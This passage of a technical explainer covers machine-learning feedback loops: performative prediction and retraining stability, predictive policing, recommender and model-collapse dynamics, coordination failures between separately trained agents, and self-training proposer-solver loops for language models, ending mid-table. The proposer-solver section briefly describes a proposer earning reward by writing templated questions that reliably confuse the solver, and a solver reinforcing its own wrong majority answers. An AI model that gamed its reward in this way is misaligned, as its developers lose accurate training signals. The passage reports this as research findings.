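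### Randomising over several models

Farina and Perdomo remove the restrictions on the distribution map by changing the definition of stability. They let the institution draw a model at random from a collection for each prediction. This mixture of models is performatively stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

They proved that any no-regret algorithm produces a stable mixture of models, however the population reacts. The institution keeps the models from every round and, after the last one, chooses among them with equal probability. An algorithm is no-regret if its average loss exceeds that of the best fixed model on the same data by an amount that shrinks to zero over many rounds. Online gradient descent has this property for convex losses (losses that never curve downwards). Retraining on the entire history does too, if the loss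 also has the curvature that the earlier theorem required.

The proof starts from the regret guarantee, which compares the models with every fixed alternative on the data points that actually appeared. Because each data point comes from the distribution produced by the model deployed in that round, chance differences between observed and expected losses average out. Neither step requires the distribution map to be smooth, or even continuous.

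In the cutoff example, if retraining uses all past outcomes instead of only the latest, the forecasts run 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and approach ½, which is also optimal in this case. Randomising between the 0 and 1 of the original cycle would not have worked, because each of those forecasts is always wrong, with a squared error of 1. A constant forecast of ½ would have had a squared error of ¼ on the same data.

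Stability in this sense is a fairly modest guarantee because it concerns an average, and the individual models may keep changing indefinitely, as with the chaotic learners in matrix games that still achieve vanishing regret. It also does not imply low performative risk, but it is always attainable. A single stable model may not exist, and Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by some margin, finding one can be as hard as a class of problems that includes computing Nash equilibria, even when the loss is well behaved.

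The result extends to several learners whose models jointly affect the data, as when competing navigation apps all influence traffic.

Every round of these algorithms requires deploying a new model and watching how people respond, which can be slow and expensive. A large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) presents a method for convex losses that needs fewer deployments. After each deployment, it rules out part of the remaining space of models, much as a binary search does. It needs about d log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of adjustable settings and ε is now the permitted error. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles the number of deployments with this method, but multiplies it by about ten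 thousand with ordinary gradient descent.

They also proved that, when high accuracy is required, no method can do much better in the worst case. If the classical condition holds, or εβ/γ is exactly 1, averaging the settings of all the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. This could be practical for a small scoring model with 20 settings, but not for a neural network with billions, where d deployments are infeasible and the loss isn't convex in the settings anyway.

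### Outside influences

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) represents this by drawing a share α of the data from an outside source that may drift over time, while the remaining 1 − α responds to the model. The outside data weaken the feedback, so the convergence factor falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ.

In the divergent example with a slope of 1.2, an outside share above one sixth makes retraining converge. Suppose the share is a quarter and the outside outcomes average 1. Each retraining replaces θ with 1 + 0.9θ, so θ converges to 10. If the outside average later rises to 2, the stable forecast rises to 12.5, so the loop converges but magnifies the outside change two and a half times. Lee and Zrnic's bound on the extra loss from retraining grows with the total distance that the stable point moves, so retraining works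 well under slow drift and badly under rapid fluctuation.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining converges to when the model's influence is strong. He assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model and a feedback term equal to b times the current prediction. Each retraining multiplies the effect of the starting point by b, so that effect grows if b is above 1. But developers commonly add a penalty on large predictions, usually to stop a model from overfitting. With a penalty of strength δ on the squared prediction, the factor becomes b/(1 + δ), so a large enough penalty brings it below 1 however strong the positive feedback is.

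With b = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the forecast in the example converges to about 3.3. The mean outcome at that forecast is 5, so the forecast stays a third too low, however many times the model is retrained. The penalty preserves the pattern of the stable signal across inputs but at the wrong scale. That is fine for a ranking, where only the order of the items matters, but not for a loan model whose predictions set an interest rate.

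For rankings, Hardt also considers rescaling the predictions to a fixed size after every round. Their direction then approaches the direction of the stable signal however strong the positive feedback is, but more slowly when the feedback is stronger. If the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, predictions that start at a right angle to the signal are within about 14 degrees of it after 20 rounds.

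### Errors that carry over between rounds

These convergence results describe or bound average behaviour. Someone who has retrained a model a few times on limited data may also want to know how uncertain its settings are. The usual confidence interval, which should contain the true value in, say, 95% of repetitions, reflects only the sampling error in the latest data. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that an earlier, imperfect estimate had already shifted the distribution those data came from, so part of the old error carries over into the new estimate.

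In the forecasting example, when the slope is 0.5, half of each round's error carries into the next. If the sampling error is about the same size each round, the total variance settles at 4/3 of what the usual formula gives, and a nominal 95% interval around the estimate contains the stable forecast about 91% of the time. At a slope of 0.9, the figure is only about 61%. Collecting more data each round narrows both intervals but does not fix their coverage.

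Gao and colleagues derive formulas that track the inherited error from round to round. The formulas require an estimate of how sensitive the data are to the model, which the researchers get by deploying slightly altered versions of the model and comparing the results. They tested their methods on synthetic data, on a simulation built from a study of an educational intervention, and on a language-model router, which chooses which responses the system samples and then learns from them. In all three, conventional intervals could contain the stable point much less often than they should.

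### Predictive policing

A model can distort its own training data just by changing where people look. Police departments have used software to predict where crime will occur and to send patrols there. Patrols then record crimes in the places they visit, and those records become training data. Lum and Isaac simulated this loop in 2016 with historical records from Oakland, California, and estimates of drug use across the city. In the simulation, the PredPol software repeatedly sent officers to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions diverged from the estimated crime rates.

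Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the result with an urn model. One officer covers two regions, A and B. Red balls in the urn represent A and black balls represent B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the corresponding region and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

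If both regions have the same crime rate, the proportion of red balls settles to a random value whose distribution depends only on the initial contents. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split between the regions is equally likely, so the officer would never discover that their crime rates are the same. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the share of patrols sent to the second region tends to 100%.

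That limit can be very far off. By a standard approximation for such urns, when the rates are 10% and 11%, the number of B balls must grow about 2,000-fold to halve the ratio of A balls to B balls. Over any realistic period, the split would mostly reflect the initial records and early luck. Lock-in happens sooner when crime rates differ more. It also happens sooner when old records are discarded, because each new incident then changes the proportions more. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland regions, removing 1% of the balls each round, and found that patrols converged on the region with more crime within 1,000 days. If patrols had been allocated in proportion to crime rates, that region would have received 56.7% of them. Ensign and colleagues report similar results when no balls are removed.

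Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby, and these reports greatly weaken the feedback loop. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derived gives the first Oakland region about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%, an error that persists but does not keep growing. This result assumes that residents everywhere report crime in proportion to its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues consider doubtful.

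Their correction discards a fraction of each region's discovered incidents equal to that region's share of patrols. Suppose regions A and B have equal crime, but 90% of patrols go to A. Officers will discover nine times as many incidents in A as in B. If the system drops 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, equal numbers remain. Weighting each record by the inverse of its region's patrol rate would have the same effect on average. Survey statisticians have long used such weights when some people are more likely to be sampled than others.

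The correction only filters the inputs, so a department could apply it without access to the software's internals. In simulations with PredPol, the uncorrected predictions varied wildly from run to run, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right value. The correction accounts for where officers look, but it doesn't help if they record the same behaviour as a crime in one neighbourhood and ignore it in another. The urn model also leaves out any effect that patrols have on crime itself.

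The loop amplifies whatever pattern the first records contain, even if people expect a different one. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore using data from 2019–2020. Both PredPol and simpler hot-spot methods produced feedback loops. When the simulation used all crime records, patrols concentrated mostly in White neighbourhoods. PredPol amplified bias faster than the hot-spot methods, but on average it was fairer and more accurate. Like the Oakland results, these come from simulations and don't establish what happened in actual policing.

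### Recommender systems

Recommender systems have a version of the same problem because they learn from clicks on items they select for display. Hardt gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which increases their watch time. The stable signal would be something like the video's quality.

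Hardt argues that suitably regularised retraining will eventually settle on quality, even if display position accounts for 90% of a click and quality for only 10%. This follows from the mathematics above in the simplest version of his model, where feedback is equally strong for every video.

The conclusion is less secure when feedback varies between videos, which Hardt's model also allows. Suppose video A has quality 1 and video B has quality 0.8, and quality contributes a tenth of its value to watch time. Promotion has a stronger effect on B, perhaps because B has a catchier title, so the feedback coefficient is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B. Ordinary retraining settles at predictions of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, which puts the worse video first. A penalty on large predictions restores the right order only if δ is above 1. The platform would have to know that quality and susceptibility to promotion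 differ, which it can't learn from watch times alone.

Retraining provides some information about the feedback. If three successive predictions for a video are 0, 1 and 1.9, the second change is 0.9 times the first, so the feedback coefficient is 0.9 and the stable prediction is 10. Hardt shows that a developer can calculate the stable prediction from two retrainings, whereas ordinary retraining would take 22 rounds to come within 10% of it. But the calculation is sensitive to small changes. If interest in the video happened to grow by 0.1 in the second round, the third prediction would be 2, the estimated coefficient would be 1, and there would appear to be no stable prediction.

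The influence of ranking on behaviour is the best-supported part of the loop in the real world. Hardt, Farina and Perdomo all cite a 2024 study of online search by Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt as evidence that a model's influence can be strong and abrupt. This establishes only the first half of the loop. Showing that a recommender's past choices also distort what it learns would require following it through several retrainings and comparing it with a version trained on clicks from randomly ordered items. The watch-time example is a mathematical illustration and does not measure a real platform.

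Random ordering also helps keep every relevant item appearing in the data, a condition Hardt's proofs rely on. A platform that stops showing a video gets no further evidence about its quality, just as a police department learns little about a region it has stopped patrolling.

### Training on model-generated data

Language models now produce text that ends up in the training data of later models. Hardt cites Shumailov et al. and Alemohammad et al., who found that models degenerate when they are repeatedly trained on generated data, a process known as model collapse. He also cites Gerstgrasser et al., who found that keeping the earlier data can prevent collapse. Both findings can be correct, as a simple example with a bell curve shows.

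Suppose a developer fits a bell curve to 100 real measurements by calculating their mean and variance, generates 100 new values from the curve, discards the old ones and fits again. The average squared distance of 100 values from their own mean is, on average, 99% of the true variance of the distribution they came from, so the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation. After 100 generations it is 37% of the original, and after 500 it is less than 1%.

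The mean also drifts, and the variance of its total displacement eventually equals that of the original data. The curve therefore ends up concentrated around a single value, typically about one standard deviation from the true mean. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance, the textbook correction, doesn't prevent the collapse. The expected variance then stays constant, but only because a few runs have very large variances. In a typical run, the variance still shrinks by about 1% per generation.

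The variance shrinks much less if the developer keeps all the data. Each generation adds 100 generated values to the pool and fits the curve to the whole pool, including the original 100 measurements. In generation k, the expected variance falls by a fraction of only 1/(100k²), because the new values make up a shrinking share of the pool. Even after many generations, the expected variance never drops below 98.4% of the original.

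A dataset that stays the same size, unlike the accumulated pool, also keeps the variance from collapsing if it always contains some fresh real data. With 90 generated values and 10 new measurements in each generation, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the true variance.

Rare items are lost more easily than the overall spread. If a word makes up 1% of the data, there is a 37% chance that it will be missing from 100 samples. If it is missing, a model that copies the observed frequencies will never produce it, and neither will any successor trained only on that model's output. Real training sets are much larger, so common words would disappear much more slowly, but some facts and phrasings always appear only a handful of times. The bell curve therefore illustrates the mechanism but can't be used to predict how quickly a large language model would deteriorate.

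Hardt's own analysis removes sampling error by assuming unlimited data and a perfect fit. A model trained only on its own output then stays the same, including any initial errors, rather than collapsing. If a fixed share of each training set is fresh real data, the initial error shrinks by a constant factor each round. The error still shrinks toward zero if that share declines slowly, as in ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, but if the shares are ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains forever.

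Keeping all past data helps protect the real data a developer already has, but it is a poor way to correct a model that was wrong to begin with. Suppose 10% of the data added each round is real and 90% is generated. If the developer trains only on the latest additions, the initial error halves in about seven rounds. If the developer trains on the entire pool, halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed, because the pool preserves old mistakes.

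The disagreement over model collapse is largely about which of these situations developers are in. Hardt notes that developers rarely discard data in practice, which counts against the most alarming scenario, where each generation is trained only on the output of the last. A harder problem is that the calculations require knowing how much of the data is real. If a developer collects new text from the web and some of it is unlabelled model output, the share of real data is smaller than it appears, and if that output resembles what the developer's own model produces, it adds no independent information. Developers who deliberately train on generated data, including those who use one model to set tasks for another, usually filter it first. Whether this helps depends on whether the filter adds information from outside the loop, for example by running a program to check that it works, or merely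 reflects the preferences of a similar model.

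## Why can components trained together fail with new partners?

Joint training rewards components for working well with each other. If several joint solutions are equally good, separate training runs can arrive at different ones, because the reward doesn't favor any one of them. A component from one run can then fail with a partner from another, even though each did perfectly with the partner it trained with.

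A code with two signals and two meanings is about the smallest example. A sender sees A or B, each equally likely, and sends a 0 or a 1. A receiver sees only the signal and guesses the meaning, and both get a reward if the guess is right. There are two perfect codes. Suppose one training run settles on 0 for A and 1 for B, and a second run settles on the reverse. The payoff table gives the share of correct guesses for each pairing:

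| | Receiver from run 1 | Receiver from run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender from run 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Sender from run 2 | 0% | 100% |

The mixed pairs are wrong every time, whereas a receiver that ignored the signal would be right half the time.

The code a run ends up with depends on chance. If the sender follows the first code with probability ½ + u and the receiver with probability ½ + v, the guess is right with probability ½ + 2uv. When u and v are both zero, neither learner can gain by changing alone, so this is a fixed point, but it is unstable. Each gradient step adds 2ηv to u and 2ηu to v. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, a bias of 0.001 in both grows by 20% a round and becomes a perfect code after about 35 rounds. A bias of −0.001 in both grows into the reverse code just as quickly. These learners share one objective, so they don't circle like the opponents in the xy game, and the two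 runs would produce identical training curves.

With more signals, independent runs are less likely to agree by luck. Ten meanings and ten signals allow more than 3.6 million perfect codes, and a sender and receiver with independently chosen codes will, on average, communicate one meaning in ten correctly.

### Measuring the mismatch

Cross-play tests components with partners from other training runs. Researchers train the same system several times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance events. They pair the first component from every run with the second component from every run and record the scores in a square matrix. The diagonal holds the pairs that trained together. If D is the average score on the diagonal and O is the average of the other entries, the proportional loss is (D − O)/D.

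If ten runs of the two-signal code split evenly between the two solutions, each sender matches four of the nine receivers from other runs. D is then 100%, O is about 44%, and the loss is about 56%. Every pair is either always right or always wrong, so it helps to look at the matrix as well as the average.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced this measure, which they called joint-policy correlation, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained pairs of agents in small grid worlds where each agent could see only part of the map. In laser tag, an agent scores by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. In gathering, both collect apples, and in pathfind, both score once each has reached its destination. The matrices record the two agents' combined score.

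The left half of the table below shows agents that learned independently, each treating the other as part of its environment. The right half shows a remedy, which is to train each policy against a mixture of other policies instead of a single partner.

| Game and map | D, one partner | O | Loss | D, mixture | O | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 6% |
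| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 13% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | none |

These losses follow from the averages in the table. For small3, Lanctot and colleagues print 62.5% and 8.2%, which don't match their own averages.

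On the smallest laser-tag map, agents could see almost everything but still lost a third of their score when paired with a partner from another training run. The loss grew on larger maps, where more of the action was out of view. It almost vanished in the games gathering and pathfind, presumably because they require little coordination. So the problem requires both joint training and a task with several incompatible ways to succeed.

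Training against mixtures of policies removed most of the loss in laser tag. On small4, mixtures built up over three levels cut the loss to 25%, five levels cut it to 16%, and ten levels did barely better. But in pathfind, where there was hardly any loss to remove, partners that had trained together scored 17% lower with this method.

Proportional losses are hard to compare between games because they depend on where the scoring starts. If agents score 20 with the partners they trained with and 10 with new partners, the loss is 50%. If the game also gave every team 80 points for taking part, the scores would be 100 and 90, and the same 10-point drop would be a loss of 10%.

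### Conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint about a colour or number, discards a card or plays one. The players try to build a stack of each colour in number order, for at most 25 points. Hints are scarce, so good players use each one to convey more than its literal meaning. Agents that train together can do this using conventions that no outsider would guess.

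In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents to play the card game Hanabi with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network design. The base method, SAD, was the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi at the time. They found an agent that hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card".

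| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 89% |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 36% |
| SAD with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 27% |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 8% |

The four methods score within 0.2 points of one another in self-play, where agents play with the partners they trained with, so a developer who looked only at those scores would see no sign of the problem.

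Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called Other-Play, which uses the symmetries of a game. These are relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi. During training, each agent plays under its own random relabelling, so an agreement that depends on a particular colour no longer helps the agents score.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together in self-play learn to agree on one of the nine, but agents from separate training runs match only about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Agents trained with Other-Play choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can still tell apart when the levers are relabelled.

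Other-Play works only if something in the game sets one solution apart. In the two-signal code, swapping the signals turns each perfect code into the other, so every policy scores 50% under Other-Play. The method also doesn't rule out conventions that stay the same after relabelling. One Hanabi agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are swapped. The card-prediction task helped in a different way, by training agents to predict whether each card was playable, which encouraged them to act on what hints literally reveal.

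Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. The players averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. The Other-Play bot did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons on the same deck and worse in three. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed. Agents can therefore play well with one another and still be poor partners for people.

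Adding a third player makes coordination harder. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in three-player self-play but 17.36 when each player came from a different training run. The gap was much smaller for agents trained with off-belief learning, whose first level uses no conventions.

Cross-play between seeds might be too easy a test, since two companies' training code would also differ. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked this by using 22 variants of the code to train Other-Play agents for another cooperative game, Yokai. They discarded the 11 variants that played poorly even in self-play. Among the rest, there was no meaningful difference between pairs from the same variant, which averaged 4.89 points, and pairs from different variants, which averaged 4.85. This is reassuring, but it covers one game and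 one coordination method, and a single team wrote all the variants.

### Human partners

Human partners add difficulties that cross-play between machines doesn't measure. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many onion soups as they can. Agents trained with copies of themselves, or within a population of similar agents, did very well together but far worse when paired with a model of a human player.

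As a simple alternative, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a network to imitate the players. An agent that practised with this imitation did much better with a second imitation, built from games they had held back. It also did better with real people, though by a smaller margin. Practising with the imitation helped even though it predicted real players poorly.

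They also explain why self-play had worked so well against people in competitive games such as Go. If an agent in a zero-sum game plans for the strongest reply, a human mistake can only help it. In their example, the agent chooses a branch that guarantees 3 points and gets 7 when the human errs. In a cooperative game, an agent that expects a perfect partner chooses the branch that would earn 8 with one, but gets 1 when the human errs. The agent fails because it has never had to deal with a partner who makes mistakes, and this can happen even without a private convention.

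Partners may also want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes more moves than onion soup. An agent trained with a pool of onion-cooking partners spoiled the plan of a person who preferred tomatoes. Adding more partners would not have helped if they all cooked onions.

Later work therefore tried to make training partners differ in useful ways. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on a deliberately varied set of conventions and tested it with 25 people. This agent was the only one of four to score above the average for a person paired with an expert human, though the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.045). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both partners and kitchens. It reports better results than several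 earlier methods, including the one from 2023, in tests with 73 people in two kitchens.

An agent can also work out its partner's habits during play. In the two-signal code, a receiver that learns what one signal means can tell which code the sender is using. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to Overcooked and a football simulator. They first train many partners with hidden preferences, such as a liking for certain ingredients, along with an agent that responds as well as possible to each one. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learns to predict the best response from a record of earlier games with the same partner. Its weights stay fixed during use, so it adapts to a partner only through this record.

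CooT starts with an empty record and adapts within a few games. Wang and colleagues report that it beat methods based on diverse training partners, fine-tuning and other rapid adaptation, and that people preferred it as a collaborator. Its machine test partners were new to it, but they came from the same procedure as its training partners, so a person with habits outside that range could still be harder to adapt to. A one-off encounter also wouldn't give it the few games it needs to adapt.

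### A planner and a controller in one robot

Modules of a single system can develop private conventions too. Some robots divide their work between a planner, which sets intermediate goals, and a controller, which moves the arm towards them. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that generates images of how the scene should look at each stage, and a controller that tries to make the scene match each image in turn.

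They first trained the planner and the controller separately on recordings of people operating a simulated robot arm. They then ran the two modules together and kept the attempts in which the robot completed its task as new training data. To find out which module benefited, they retrained the planner, the controller or both on a set of successful attempts the same size as the original data, and tested all four combinations of original and retrained modules. In the tests, the robot received 1,000 sequences of up to five instructions.

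| Planner | Controller | Average tasks completed in a row | Completed all five | Error at the last goal image (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 2.69 | 29.0% | 16.73 |
| Retrained | Original | 2.45 | 24.4% | 14.58 |
| Original | Retrained | 2.86 | 33.4% | 15.60 |
| Retrained | Retrained | 2.89 | 34.7% | 12.80 |

Retraining only the planner made its goals easier to reach but lowered the success rate. Grislain and colleagues explain that a goal image doesn't fully determine what the arm should do, since the same picture of a gripper near a block is compatible with both a good grasp and a bad one. The original controller had learned to fill in the missing details from goals in the human recordings, and the new planner's goals were subtly different.

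Retraining made the controller better at following this system's planner but slightly worse at following goals from other sources. When both controllers received goals taken from expert demonstrations, the original succeeded on 90.0% of tasks and the retrained one on 87.6%. Cross-play detects this kind of loss from specialisation.

In Grislain and colleagues' system, the effect of retraining the planner depends on the controller it is paired with. Retraining the planner lowers performance by 0.24 tasks with the original controller and raises it by 0.03 with the retrained one. But retraining the controller alone provides 0.17 of the total gain of 0.20 tasks, so the results only partly support their claim that co-adaptation is a core driver of the system's gains.

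Over three rounds of the full method, the average rose much further, from 2.69 to 4.28. But the dataset also grew in every round, and the matched comparison covers only the first round, so it's unclear how much of the later improvement came from better coordination and how much from more data.

### Teams of language-model agents

Developers have begun to train language models as teams, with one model planning, another searching and a third writing the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) identifies Moonshot's Kimi Agent Swarm as the clearest public example of a system trained to coordinate others. Moonshot says the system can coordinate up to 300 sub-agents. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer teams of coding agents, but don't disclose in their public documents whether they train the coordination itself.

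Joint training of such teams can become unstable before the question of new partners even arises. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, trace one cause to the way a common training method, GRPO, grades its attempts. GRPO runs the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward, R, with the group's mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ:

advantage = (R − μ)/σ

Training uses the group's mean score as a baseline, making an attempt's outputs more likely if the attempt scores above it and less likely if the attempt scores below it. In a team, every agent that took part in an attempt gets the same advantage. But some agents act only in certain attempts, so the group's mean is the wrong baseline for them.

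Suppose a team makes eight attempts at a question and seven succeed. Each success has an advantage of 0.38 and the failure has an advantage of −2.65. If the search agent acted only in the failed attempt and one of the successful ones, its average advantage is −1.13 instead of zero. A constant offset like this would cancel out over enough samples, but it adds noise to any one update.

Feng and colleagues show that the average squared size of an agent's gradient is multiplied by roughly

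(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²)/σ²

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over the steps at which agent k acted. For the search agent in this example, the factor is about 3.6. If it had searched three times in the failed attempt and once in the successful one, the factor would be about 5.3.

The remedy replaces μ and σ with μₖ and σₖ, so that each agent's steps are compared only with that agent's other steps. The search agent's success then has an advantage of 1 and its failure has an advantage of −1. The factor is exactly 1.

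They tested this on a team in which a verifier decides whether to call a search agent or have an answer agent respond. When each role had its own 7-billion-parameter model, the team trained with ordinary GRPO learned to stop calling the search agent. Its average accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 42.1% for a single agent trained alone. Per-agent normalisation raised the team's accuracy to 43.8%. Using each agent's own mean with the shared standard deviation gave 39.1%, while using the shared mean with each agent's own standard deviation gave 42.9%, so differences in the spread of rewards seem to have mattered more than differences in their average.

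That collapse accounts for most of the headline 15.2% improvement on search tasks, a relative figure averaged over four set-ups. In the other three set-ups, accuracy rose by about 1 to 2.4 percentage points. On mathematics problems, the gains were between 2 and 5 points.

The mismatch probably doesn't fully explain the sudden jumps in gradient size that Feng and colleagues observed. Their proof covers a mismatch that grows without limit, but in a group of n attempts, no squared advantage can exceed n − 1. The search experiments used groups of five, so the factor could be at most 4, enough to roughly double the size of a typical gradient. Larger jumps would have to build up over several updates or have another cause. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of instability remain, including credit assignment, since an agent that contributed nothing to a successful attempt still shares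 its reward.

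## Can models keep improving by training each other?

The teams of language models described above learned from tasks that people supplied. In a proposer-solver loop, the models also supply the tasks. A proposer writes problems, a solver attempts them, and both learn from the results. Improvement might then continue after human-written problems run out, because a better solver leads the proposer to write harder ones.

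*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds such a loop for mathematics without any human-written problems or answers. It starts with two copies of one language model, one as proposer and one as solver, and trains them in turns.

In the first half of each round, the solver stays fixed. The proposer writes a question and the solver answers it ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

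reward = 1 − 2|p − ½|

The proposer's reward for a question is 1 when half of the answers match, 0.4 when eight out of ten do, and 0 when they all do. The proposer loses some of this reward if the question is worded much like others in the same batch. GRPO, the training method that Dr. MAS modified, then makes the proposer more likely to write high-scoring questions.

In the second half, the proposer stays fixed and writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, even if it is wrong. A filter keeps only the questions where three to seven of the ten answers match the label. The solver then trains on these questions, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. The next round begins with the updated solver.

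After three rounds, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter solver model on seven mathematics benchmarks had risen from 42.6% to 49.1%, nearly as much as when Huang and colleagues trained it on a human-labelled dataset. About a third of the gain didn't depend on mutual adaptation, since training the solver on questions from an untrained proposer raised its average to 45.0%.

### How a vote can reinforce a mistake

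Suppose six of the solver's ten answers to a question are the same wrong number, three are right and one is a different wrong answer. Then p is 0.6, so the proposer gets a reward of 0.8, and the question passes the filter with the wrong number as its label. If the solver's attempts during training split the same way, GRPO gives the wrong number an advantage of +0.82 and the right answer an advantage of −1.22. Training therefore makes the solver more likely to repeat the mistake and less likely to answer correctly.

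More votes would make this worse. If the solver gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise, the result of ten votes is wrong 63% of the time and a tie 20% of the time. With a hundred votes, the result is wrong 97% of the time. If training on similar questions raises the solver's error rate to 70%, the result of even ten votes is wrong 85% of the time.

But voting can also help. If the solver is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over many numbers, the right answer usually gets the most votes, which makes the label more reliable than a single attempt. Voting amplifies whichever answer is already most common, much as the sender and receiver in the two-signal code amplify whichever code they already lean towards. So a solver can learn from its own votes as long as it is right more often than it makes any particular mistake.

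The proposer's reward makes this condition harder to meet. The reward is highest when only half of the solver's answers match, so the most common answer has fairly weak support. An ambiguous question can also earn the full reward if half of the answers reflect one reading and half another.

Huang and colleagues checked the labels against answers from GPT-4o, which they treated as correct. The questions became harder over three rounds, and the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 63%. In a separate check with Gemini, the share fell from 71% to 49% over three rounds, then to 42% in the fourth. The solver's benchmark average also dropped in the fourth round, to 46.5%.

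The researchers doubt that wrong labels fully explain the decline. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got worse after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were right. This rules out a single threshold of label accuracy for all models, but wrong labels might still explain the decline if they harm smaller models more.

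Using one model for both roles made the problem worse. Performance peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of the labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

### Why board games are different

Self-play has been very successful in games such as Go, where the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. Two copies of a Go program may share a blind spot, but their agreement has no effect on how a game is scored. The rules are an external anchor, a check from outside the loop that the players cannot alter.

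Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that an opponent in a game can't remain challenging without improving. But a proposer that writes questions in ordinary language can earn its reward with a few templates that reliably confuse the solver. A game's rules don't guarantee steady progress either, so developers also train game-playing programs against varied opponents to reduce cycling and keep them from settling on narrow strategies.

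Code can provide a similar check because a computer can run it. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model proposes and solves coding tasks, and running the code verifies both the tasks and the answers. A reliable check doesn't necessarily produce faster gains. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the same 4-billion-parameter model averaged 46.4% on the mathematics benchmarks after Absolute Zero training, lower than after R-Zero training, although Absolute Zero trained it only on code.

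### Filtering tasks and rewarding answers

A check from outside the loop can decide which tasks to train on, which answers to reward, or both. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates these two uses. In its main experiment, one 4-billion-parameter model is both the proposer, which writes a Python program and an input, and the solver, which predicts what the program will print.

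The filter, called a gate, runs each program twice and admits it to the training pool only if it works and prints the same thing both times. With the filter off, the pool admits anything in the right format. The solver receives a reward either for giving the correct output or for agreement, which is the share of its 16 answers that match the one being scored. The proposer receives more reward when the solver fails, with failure judged against either the program's true output or the output the proposer claimed.

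They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language with 15 operations, whose programs always produce a single whole number. The table gives the final accuracy on test questions.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correctness | True output | 71% | 61% |
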